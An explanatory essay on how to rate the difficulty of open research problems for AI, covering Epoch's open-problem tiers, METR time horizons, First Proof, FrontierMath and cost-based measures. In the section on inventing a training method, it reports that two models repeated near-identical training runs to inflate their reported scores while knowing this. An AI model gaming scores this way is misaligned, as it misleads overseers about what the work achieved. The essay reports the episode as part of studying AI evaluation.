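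These tiers rank problems by notability. Only the lowest tier's definition refers to how old a problem is or how many people have tried it, and none refers to how much work a solution should take. The tiers are still easy to read as a scale of difficulty, and Romik himself writes of the problems with "the highest difficulty classification" in the board members' comments that Epoch AI published. Notability and difficulty may well be correlated, since mathematicians put more work into notable problems and those that remain unsolved tend to be hard, but this would have to be shown.

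When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lowest to avoid having to downgrade a problem after someone solved it.

Some of the problems probably have no solution of the required form. Many require finding an object that may not exist, and others may have a solution too large for the verifier to handle. For the pilot, Epoch aimed for problems that contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though contributors were often very unsure of estimates between 50% and 80%. For the full set, Epoch thinks the share with no solution is very likely over 10% and probably under 40%, or between 5 and 20 of the 50 problems. A failed search looks the same whether the solution does not exist or is just hard to find, so failures on a single problem are weak evidence of its difficulty.

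### What became of the ratings

Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the problems when it launched the pilot. The models could generally solve "warm-ups", which are variants with known answers, but showed little promise on the actual problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it. Since then, mathematicians and AI systems have solved at least eight of the problems.

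The first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian had contributed the problem and placed it in the lowest tier. He and Paul Larson had posed it in a 2019 paper but failed to solve it then, and several later attempts had also failed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own test set-up. Luck is a poor explanation for models from three companies succeeding within weeks of each other. The problem was within reach of that generation of models, although Brian and Larson had tried it repeatedly.

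Two other solved problems in the lowest tier require new records. One concerns genus 2 curves and requires a point whose "order", a measure of how soon its multiples repeat, is a prime number of at least 31. The previous record was 29. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it by searching the web in a test just before the July release. According to Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point*, a suitable curve was already in a public database, but nobody had checked it for this property. The other problem requires an elliptic curve whose rank, the number of independent rational points it has, is at least 30. The previous record of 29, set in 2024, was the first improvement in 18 years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits an internal Anthropic model, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with finding a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August and another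 of rank at least 31 three days later.

The task in the "solid result" tier was to describe explicitly the symmetries of equations over the 2-adic numbers, a number system built around divisibility by 2. In June, Claude Fable 5 produced a description that the verifier accepted. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q_2*, this was strong evidence, but not proof, that the description was correct. David Roe, who contributed the problem, and David Turturean later wrote up the full solution.

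Two "major advances" followed. *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gave an explicit polynomial for M23. Mathematicians had shown between 1984 and 1989 that the other 25 sporadic groups are Galois groups over Q, but M23 "resisted every attempt for nearly four decades" (Jackson, 2026, *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*). The team had worked with AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch at first marked the problem as solved by humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such collaborations.

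The other major advance comes from voting theory. The problem was to find an election in which every committee is unfair, in a precise sense, to some group of voters. Becker, Greger and Peters proved, after a long interactive session with GPT-6 Astra, that no such election exists. Peters doubts that the team would have found the proof without the model, but thinks the model could not have found it from a simple prompt. Epoch AI counts the problem as solved in *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, although nobody could have solved it as stated.

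One "breakthrough" problem has a solution as well. In 1979 Roger Apéry proved that the infinite sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The problem asks for proofs in Apéry's style for other famous constants, most naturally the same sum with fifth powers. Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* reports a proof for the fifth-power sum, with a version checked in Lean, but the proof does not take the form the problem asked for. It also reports a proof by an OpenAI model in October for another target, Catalan's constant.

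| Problem | Tier set in advance | Noted in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | Publishable, and fairly likely to raise new questions | AI solution in March 2026; Brian planned to publish it |
| Genus 2 curve | Moderately interesting | Record of 29 | The answer was in a public database |
| Elliptic curve | Moderately interesting | Epoch hoped a solution would bring a useful new idea | Human + AI; the record rose by two in three days |
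| 2-adic symmetries | Solid result | Would fill a gap in the explicit theory | AI solution, with a full proof later |
| M23 | Major advance | 3–12 months for an expert; 95–99% solvable | Solved by a team working with AI |
| Fair committees | Major advance | Such an election might not exist | Human + AI proof that it does not |
| Irrational constants | Breakthrough | Asked for proofs in Apéry's style | Human + AI, by another route |

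The eighth solved problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows match in exactly half the places. No one had known whether such a grid existed. Nechita (2026) recounts in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge announced one on X, along with others that fill every gap up to order 2,000, and described the work as "weekend fun" with two colleagues and Claude. Epoch provisionally credits the solution to AI.

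The first solution, in March, was to a problem in the lowest tier, and one in the top tier followed by autumn, but this order could be due to chance. The blog extrasmall0 counted 15 problems in the set at the time of the first solution. Four were in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", so a random pick would have come from that tier 27% of the time. The seven problems in the table split 3, 1, 2 and 1 from the lowest tier to the highest. If the tiers were equally large and had no bearing on which problems were solved, three or more of seven solutions would fall in the lowest tier 24% of the time. The split is consistent with tiers that predict nothing and with tiers that predict a fair amount.

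The solutions also did not come in order. M23 was solved in August, but two "moderately interesting" problems were still unsolved at the end of that month. Epoch AI's *Many Rational Points on a Genus-2 Curve* requires a curve that beats a record from 2008, and Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* requires polynomials that have coefficients of +1 and −1 and are unusually even in size. Solvers choose which problems to attempt, and a team may well prefer a famous problem to an easier but obscure one.

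The time guesses are harder still to test, because there is no record of how long the solvers worked. A few records would not be enough anyway. If a solver has the same chance of success in each hour of work, one solver in eight needs more than three times the median time and one in fifteen needs less than a tenth of it, so a good guess will often be far from the time a particular solver takes.

### Prizes, polls and a famous misjudgement

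Erdős rated problems by offering cash prizes for their solutions, from $10 to thousands of dollars, and he set the amounts before anyone had a solution. He offered $1,000 for a proof that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, which Endre Szemerédi found in 1975, and $10,000 for a result about large gaps between primes, which two groups proved in 2014. Because one person set all the amounts, they put problems from several fields on a single scale. But they mix difficulty with importance, most of his problems carry no prize, and a prize can attract attention that gets a problem solved sooner.

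According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom wondered if modern techniques could clear up the more obscure problems on Erdős's list, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems". This is a sensible way to find hard problems, but it identifies them only after people have tried and failed to solve them.

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers about P versus NP three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P and NP differ. That share rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among the respondents he counted as experts. This agreement doesn't show how hard a proof is to find, because nearly all researchers can agree on an answer even when none of them knows how to prove it.

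Gasarch also asked when someone would settle the question, which is closer to asking about difficulty. The replies ranged from the next few years to never. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they are not a representative sample. Unlike most expert judgement, though, the polls show how much people disagree and give dates that later readers can compare with what happened.

In the best-known failure of expert ranking, David Hilbert put three unsolved problems in exactly the wrong order of difficulty. We know his words only from Carl Ludwig Siegel's memory of a lecture around 1920, which Constance Reid retells in her biography of Hilbert. Hilbert said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might see one of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody present would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning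 that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved the last of these in 1930, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

He did better on another occasion. According to *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs* (Dougherty-Bliss, Koutschan and Zeilberger, 2021), before Hilbert presented his famous list of 23 problems in 1900, he mentioned two that he probably thought much harder. One was to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 2ⁿ + 1, and the other that the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, is irrational. Both were still open in 2021. The constant is also one of the five targets in Epoch's irrationality problem, two of which now have proofs. The 1920 lecture alone gives too low an impression of Hilbert's judgement, but a few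 anecdotes cannot establish his success rate.

Bloom concedes that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty, and that they often learn this when somebody finds a surprisingly simple proof. AI is now producing more such cases. Scientific American describes an AI-generated proof of an old conjecture about covering a graph twice with loops, which prominent mathematicians had proved only in special cases. The proof combined methods people had already tried and needed few new ideas. Some researchers don't claim to know how hard a problem is. The blog post *More on AI and math* presents two open problems that its author had been advertising since 2015, and the author admits, "I don't know how hard they really are". The main version of one has since been solved.

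### Scoring a forecast from July 2026

Predictions about AI test expert judgement differently, because the expert has to judge both the problems and the solver. All three board members made such predictions in July 2026. Bloom expected solutions to arrive in batches after new models were released, with quiet periods in between. Bloom also expected some solutions to come from people working with AI, and some soon did. Litt expected a spate of "easy" solutions over months and years and then a lull, but this prediction is too loosely dated to score.

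Romik predicted at least one "genuinely dramatic" AI result within a year. He expected any breakthrough proofs in at least that year to be fairly short and to lean heavily towards counterexamples and "rare" mathematical objects.

The dramatic results arrived within weeks, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions, around the start of August, to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a construction of a long-sought kind of group, both of which fit Romik's description. He also lists new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, limits on the size of error-correcting codes, lower bounds on the resources certain calculations require,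 and a general theorem in quantum complexity. Those four are neither counterexamples nor rare objects, so at most six of the ten results fit Romik's description.

Epoch's own problems are just as mixed. The M23 polynomial, the Hadamard matrix and the elliptic curves are rare objects, but the irrationality proofs are not. In the voting problem, people looked for a counterexample, but the result was a theorem.

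The part about length has also fared badly. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly meaning that one can describe it consistently with complex-number coordinates. Quanta Magazine reports that he wrote the paper with Claude and that it ran to nearly 100 pages. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calls it very poorly written, so its page count may overstate the length of the argument.

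Romik was therefore right to expect drama but has so far been mostly wrong about the form it would take, with over half the year left. This verdict is less certain than it should be because he set no thresholds. OpenAI's ten results count against him if "heavily" means three quarters, but might not if it means a bare majority. The meaning of "breakthrough" is equally debatable, and OpenAI chose which ten results to present.

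### Better ways to ask

Epoch could get better estimates from mathematicians at modest cost. The simplest way is to have several of them rate each problem independently before they discuss it. Suppose a typical guess of the time needed is off by a factor of ten. If nine people's errors are independent, averaging their guesses on a logarithmic scale cuts the typical error to a factor of about 2.2. But mathematicians in a field read the same papers and share beliefs about which methods can work. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of nine guesses is still typically off by a factor of about 5.6. Many people believed that the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture needed a new invention, and asking more people who shared that belief would not have revealed the mistake.

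Epoch should also publish how far the raters agree. Litt says that he does not care for some of the problems but is willing to defer to specialists, and Bloom says that tastes differ even within the board. A single published tier hides this. Raw agreement can flatter the raters, since some of it comes by chance. If two people each spread 50 problems evenly over four tiers, they will agree on about 25% of them even if both assign tiers at random. If they actually agree on 60%, a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

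κ = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Many people find it easier to say which of two problems is harder than to put a number of months on either. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such comparisons into a scale. It gives each problem a positive score *s* and assumes that

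P(rater judges *i* harder than *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Here is an invented example in which 20 mathematicians compare three problems.

| Comparison | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| B harder than A | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| C harder than B | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| C harder than A | 18 of 20 | 90% |

Only the ratios of the scores matter, so we can set A's score to 1. B's score must then be 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%, and C's must be 9, because 9/(9 + 3) is also 75%. The formula predicts that 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of raters will judge C harder than A, which matches the 18 votes. Real votes never match exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If only 11 people had judged C harder than A, no set of scores would have fitted well, which would suggest that the raters do not have a single scale of difficulty in mind.

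The method also helps with comparisons across fields, provided some raters know both fields well enough to link them. A number theorist can compare problem A with problem B, and someone who works on both number theory and graph theory can compare B with C, which puts A and C on one scale although nobody compared them directly. The scores measure opinion, so a problem scored 9 would not necessarily take three times as many hours as one scored 3. Converting scores into hours would require including some problems that people have already solved in a known time, and having raters judge them without knowing the solutions.

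Forecasts with dates and probabilities allow the most direct test. For each problem, a rater would give the probability that someone solves it by, say, the end of 2027. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. If two of ten problems are solved, a rater who gave every problem 20% scores 0.16. A rater who gave 60% to four problems, including the two that were solved, and 5% to the other six scores about 0.11, and has shown some ability to tell which problems were more likely to be solved.

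A forecast like this still combines a problem's difficulty with the attention it gets and the pace of AI progress. To isolate difficulty, the question should fix the effort, for example by asking how likely a named model is to solve the problem on a stated budget. The 68 Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to every model under equal budgets would suit such a question.

### The case for rough ratings

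Epoch has a good argument for recording even crude judgements now, without waiting for better methods. It calls its problem set "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems are, referring to the practice of publishing an experiment's plan before running it. If nobody rated a problem before it was solved, a company that calls it deep and a critic who calls it trivial have no way to show that they would have said so beforehand.

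Epoch also wrote down in advance which solutions it would discount: those in which people did much of the conceptual work, those that rest on an overlooked earlier result, those found by massive conventional computing, and those that satisfy the verifier but miss the intended achievement. Epoch adds that AI may be unusually good at problems whose answers a program can check. It wrote the caveat about overlooked results months before GPT-5.6 Sol found its genus 2 curve in a public database, so no one could fairly call the caveat an excuse made afterward.

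Epoch has nonetheless removed two problems that had AI-generated solutions. It dropped the first in March 2026 on the grounds that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. On 31 July it dropped Brian's hypergraph problem, having decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough to include. That problem dates from 2019, so it would also have failed the ten-year rule for the lowest tier. Epoch may well have been right both times, but a habit of removing problems after AI solves them would make AI progress look smaller than it was. Because Brian's rating and the removal are both on record, anyone can undo the change and count his problem among the "moderately interesting" ones that AI has solved. A fairer rule would keep each problem's original tier in every tally and print the revised tier next to it.

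## Can difficulty be measured in hours of human work?

Epoch's contributors could only guess how long an expert would need for an open problem. If people can already do a task, an evaluator can time several of them and use the typical time as the task's difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has built a closely watched measure of AI progress this way. Working hours would be a convenient scale for research too, since they apply in every field and nobody has to judge how deep a problem is, but nobody can measure them in full until someone has finished the work.

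### From timings to a time horizon

METR's task suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, each with a program that scores the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a person needs for each task. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of 1, 2 and 32 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is about 12.

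Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task usually has about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

Each AI system makes several attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results. If *p* is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

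log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

If a hypothetical system has α and β both equal to 0.69, with *t* in hours, its horizon is 2 hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

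| Time the task takes people | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The same system's 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. Neither figure is the time the system spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

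An AI system's chance of success also varies widely between tasks that take people about the same time, even near its horizon, where the average is about 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, while the fitted curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for an AI system, even where it predicts the average success rate well.

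### METR's results in November 2026

In METR's latest results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

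The growth rate is more trustworthy than the number of hours. METR's usual analysis ignores people's failed attempts, which are censored observations. Suppose two of four engineers finish a task in 4 hours and the other two give up after 8. The successes alone give a human time of 4 hours. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the best estimate of the average time needed is 24 total hours divided by two successes, or 12 hours.

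ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which is one likely source of such an error.

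The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a form of item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI systems from the systems' successes and failures, then compared these estimates with human time. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

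METR warns in the title of its November report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but only to 31 of 228. In May 2026 METR began marking measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) adds that METR has more often had to guess the human times for the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

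More long tasks would help, but timing them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A 32-hour task is still short by research standards, and timing 50 tasks of 500 hours each in the same way would take 50,000 hours.

Another problem is that much valuable work has no answer a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some tasks of this kind in METR's update. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on METR's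 hard-to-score tasks too, but hours measured on a software suite are a poor guide to how well they perform on them.

Other evidence suggests that the scale doesn't transfer well. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because METR did not measure those horizons directly. But METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and it deliberately kept the tasks in its suite clean, with complete instructions and no need for background on the project.

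### First Proof

Extending the scale to mathematics requires research problems that someone has solved but no AI system can look up. First Proof's unpublished problems meet both conditions.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten problems in February 2026. The organisers drew them from their own research and chose questions with proofs of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works, and many were not important enough to publish alone. They were still scarce, since a typical mathematician might pose and settle only a few such questions a year. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form, let anyone try the problems for about a week, and then released the solutions. They didn't control how much people helped the AI systems and didn't grade the results, so the first batch has no official score.

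In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves, giving four AI systems up to 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that makes many calls to public models and combines the results. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, and rejected, and the first two counted as a pass.

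At least one system received a pass on seven of the ten problems. On another two, the best submission needed major revisions. The systems did best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's proof of a similar theorem. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Referees often complained that solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but the hardest step only briefly.

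For the second batch, the organisers came close to recording human time by asking contributors to estimate each problem's difficulty in writing in advance, for example from how long it had taken them to solve. But a contributor's memory of one successful attempt is much weaker evidence than several timed attempts. These estimates also leave out mathematicians who tried a problem and failed, because they had no proof to submit.

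The ten problems are also not a fair sample of research lemmas. Contributors first tried their candidates on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the ten that made the final list. The systems that scored seven out of ten were slightly stronger or had more time, and they would probably have done better on an unscreened sample.

The third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a harness from Anthropic, two academic harnesses built on closed models, and one built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights. It reports that ProofCouncil, one of the academic harnesses, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system, setting aside flaws in writing and citations. Every submission from the Kimi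 K3 system contained major errors.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | February 2026 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal discussion | One of four grades | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Penalty for wrong answers | None | None | Negative scores |
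| Solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The problems, the systems and the grading all changed between batches, so the results should not be pooled into a single record of 17 solutions to 20 graded problems or read as a rising trend. The penalty for wrong answers gives systems a reason to submit nothing when they are unsure, and they had no such reason in June. The longer page limit may have let in harder problems, but nobody can correct for this because proof length is an unreliable measure of difficulty.

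Each batch also has only ten problems. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second, with ProofCouncil going from seven to nine. If ProofCouncil's 16 successes were distributed at random over the 20 problems, the third batch would have at least nine of them 29% of the time. ProofCouncil probably did improve, since it was using newer models, but these scores alone are weak evidence of that.

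First Proof could make the batches easier to compare by running an old system on the new problems. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also attempted the October problems and solved about as many as in June, the two batches would have looked similarly difficult for that system. This would still not show how many hours the problems take people.

### FrontierMath's four tiers

FrontierMath has many more problems than First Proof, and their difficulty is described directly in terms of working time. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues quote Epoch AI's description of the problems as taking specialists "hours to days to solve". Epoch sorts them into four tiers. The first three range from undergraduate level to early research, and Tier 4, added in July 2025, is meant to resemble short research projects.

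When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in 2024, each question's writer rated how much background it required and estimated how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas and then to work out the answer. The writers already knew the solutions, which often makes it hard to judge how long someone else would take to find them.

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. Because of Epoch's revision, the two scores don't cover exactly the same questions, but this is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

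Drawing conclusions from one solved Tier 4 problem is harder, because the problem may be easier than its tier suggests. The answer to each FrontierMath question is a number or formula, so that a program can grade it. A solver may find the right answer from a pattern in small cases, or by assuming something true but hard to prove, and so avoid the step that made the problem hard for its author.

Authors can also overrate a problem because they don't know how close the published literature comes to solving it, as happened in First Proof's screening for its second batch. An AI system immediately reduced one candidate to a result in the literature, and for another it found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The organisers dropped both, although the contributors were specialists who had proved the results themselves.

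If a fifth of the problems in Tier 4 were much easier than their authors thought, a system could score 20% without solving any problem that takes specialists days, but it could not score 97.6% that way. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% is therefore good evidence that it can answer questions that take specialists a long time. The tier of any single problem, however, is weak evidence of how long that problem takes.

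### Inventing a training method

Research problems outside mathematics often have no clear point at which they are solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI systems to improve on an existing method of training language models. For comparison, the test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

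Two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch measured each new method's improvement over a strong baseline as a share of the improvement from SDPO, the method developed by humans. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of SDPO's improvement.

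GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a 15% gain, while Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's gain would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% figure comes from comparing methods after similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques.

Both models also reported better results than they had earned. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Without human checks, the test would have made the task look easier for AI than it was.

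Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The task was easier for models that knew the idea but still hard, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in implementing it.

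The share of a human improvement that a model achieves is a useful measure for work that can partly succeed, but it can't be converted into hours. The first 15% of an improvement may take an afternoon and the last 15% a year, or the reverse if everything depends on one idea at the start. The test also covers only one paper, and a different one might have been much closer to methods the models could already apply.

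### Where the scale ends

Hours of failed work on an open problem can set a minimum for its difficulty but no maximum. Suppose again that 15 months of work on Epoch's M23 problem had failed. If every month had the same chance of success and the average effort needed were under five months, the chance of 15 months of failure would be below 5%, so an observer could be fairly confident that the average was at least five months. But the same failure would be unsurprising if the average were ten years or a thousand, or if there were no solution at all.

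Even the minimum number of hours is usually unknown, because records give dates rather than time worked. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 50-year-old conjecture would be assigned 100,000 hours. That figure looks like a METR measurement but is almost meaningless, because a conjecture's age doesn't show how long people worked on it.

Total hours can be a misleading measure of difficulty even when someone has counted them. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI system could do them in parallel. It counts a task as long only when its parts depend on one another, as in fixing a complex program where each repair reveals the next fault. Some open problems can be solved through many short, independent tasks. Epoch's genus 2 problem, for example, can be approached by searching a public database for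 a curve with an unusual property. This could take one person a very long time by hand, though no step is harder than checking a single curve.

Without the missing timings, one could try to extend METR's curve to research problems. The M23 problem's contributor guessed that an expert would need 3–12 months, or roughly 500–2,000 working hours. On a curve as steep as the invented one above, a system with a 27-hour horizon would have a 5% chance of solving a 500-hour problem and about a 1% chance of solving a 2,000-hour one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 500 hours about 15 months after METR's November report and 2,000 hours about 22 months after it.

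A team working with AI had already solved the M23 problem in August. This doesn't refute the curve, because people did part of the work, the guess at how many months of human work the problem needed may have been wrong, and at a 5% chance each, we should expect two or three of 50 such problems to be solved anyway. But if the curve is consistent with a solution in either 2026 or 2028, it doesn't tell us much about the difficulty of any one problem.

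The extrapolation also depends on long tasks differing from short ones only in length. A 30-hour software task comes with full instructions and a program that checks the result. Someone who spends a year on an open problem has to choose which approach to try, decide when to abandon it, and keep going without knowing whether a solution exists. METR's tasks that call for judgement and Epoch's training-method test both suggest that AI systems are weaker at this kind of work than at well-specified programming. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark score and a solution to an open research problem are different achievements and do not belong on a single scale of capability.

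Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly linear relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes humans should continue beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If the line flattens, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement could take AI systems from 30-hour tasks to 300-hour ones. If it steepens, AI systems could keep improving without completing tasks much longer than 30 hours. Finding out which would require timing several people as they complete 300-hour tasks.

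## Does the computing spent on a solution measure difficulty?

Timing people on 300-hour tasks would be slow and expensive. The computing an AI system uses is easier to measure, because software records every token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes, and each token has a price. An evaluator can also run the same model on the same problem many times, starting afresh each time, while a mathematician who has solved a problem can't try it again as if it were new.

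Such runs yield three numbers that might measure difficulty. The simplest is how many tokens or dollars the successful run used. Another is the success rate at a fixed budget, the share of attempts that succeed when each has the same spending limit. The last is the expected cost to solution, which is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of solutions.

### Why the cost of a successful run misleads

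Every attempt has a budget, and a model succeeds only if it finds the solution before the budget runs out. Suppose a model can spend $300 per attempt and each dollar has the same chance of producing the solution. The chance of success is then 1 − exp(−300/*d*), where *d* is the problem's difficulty in dollars.

| Difficulty | Success rate at $300 | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost to solution |
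|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 95% | $84 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 26% | $143 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | 3% | $149 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.3% | $150 | $100,000 |

The average cost of a successful run is nearly the same for a $1,000 problem as for a $100,000 one. When a problem is hard, a success is about equally likely to come at any point in the run's $300 budget, so successful runs cost about $150 on average.

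The success rate falls as problems get harder, but estimating a rate of 0.3% takes many attempts. The expected cost per success equals the difficulty, *d*, whatever the budget. With a $300 budget, for example, an attempt costs *d* × (1 − exp(−300/*d*)) dollars on average and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−300/*d*). Dividing the average cost by the success probability gives *d*.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski ran three models on all 492 conjectures about integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. His published averages of $6 to $10 per solved conjecture leave out the cost of failed runs. Those runs typically ended at the spending limit, so counting $50 for each failure gives a rough expected cost.

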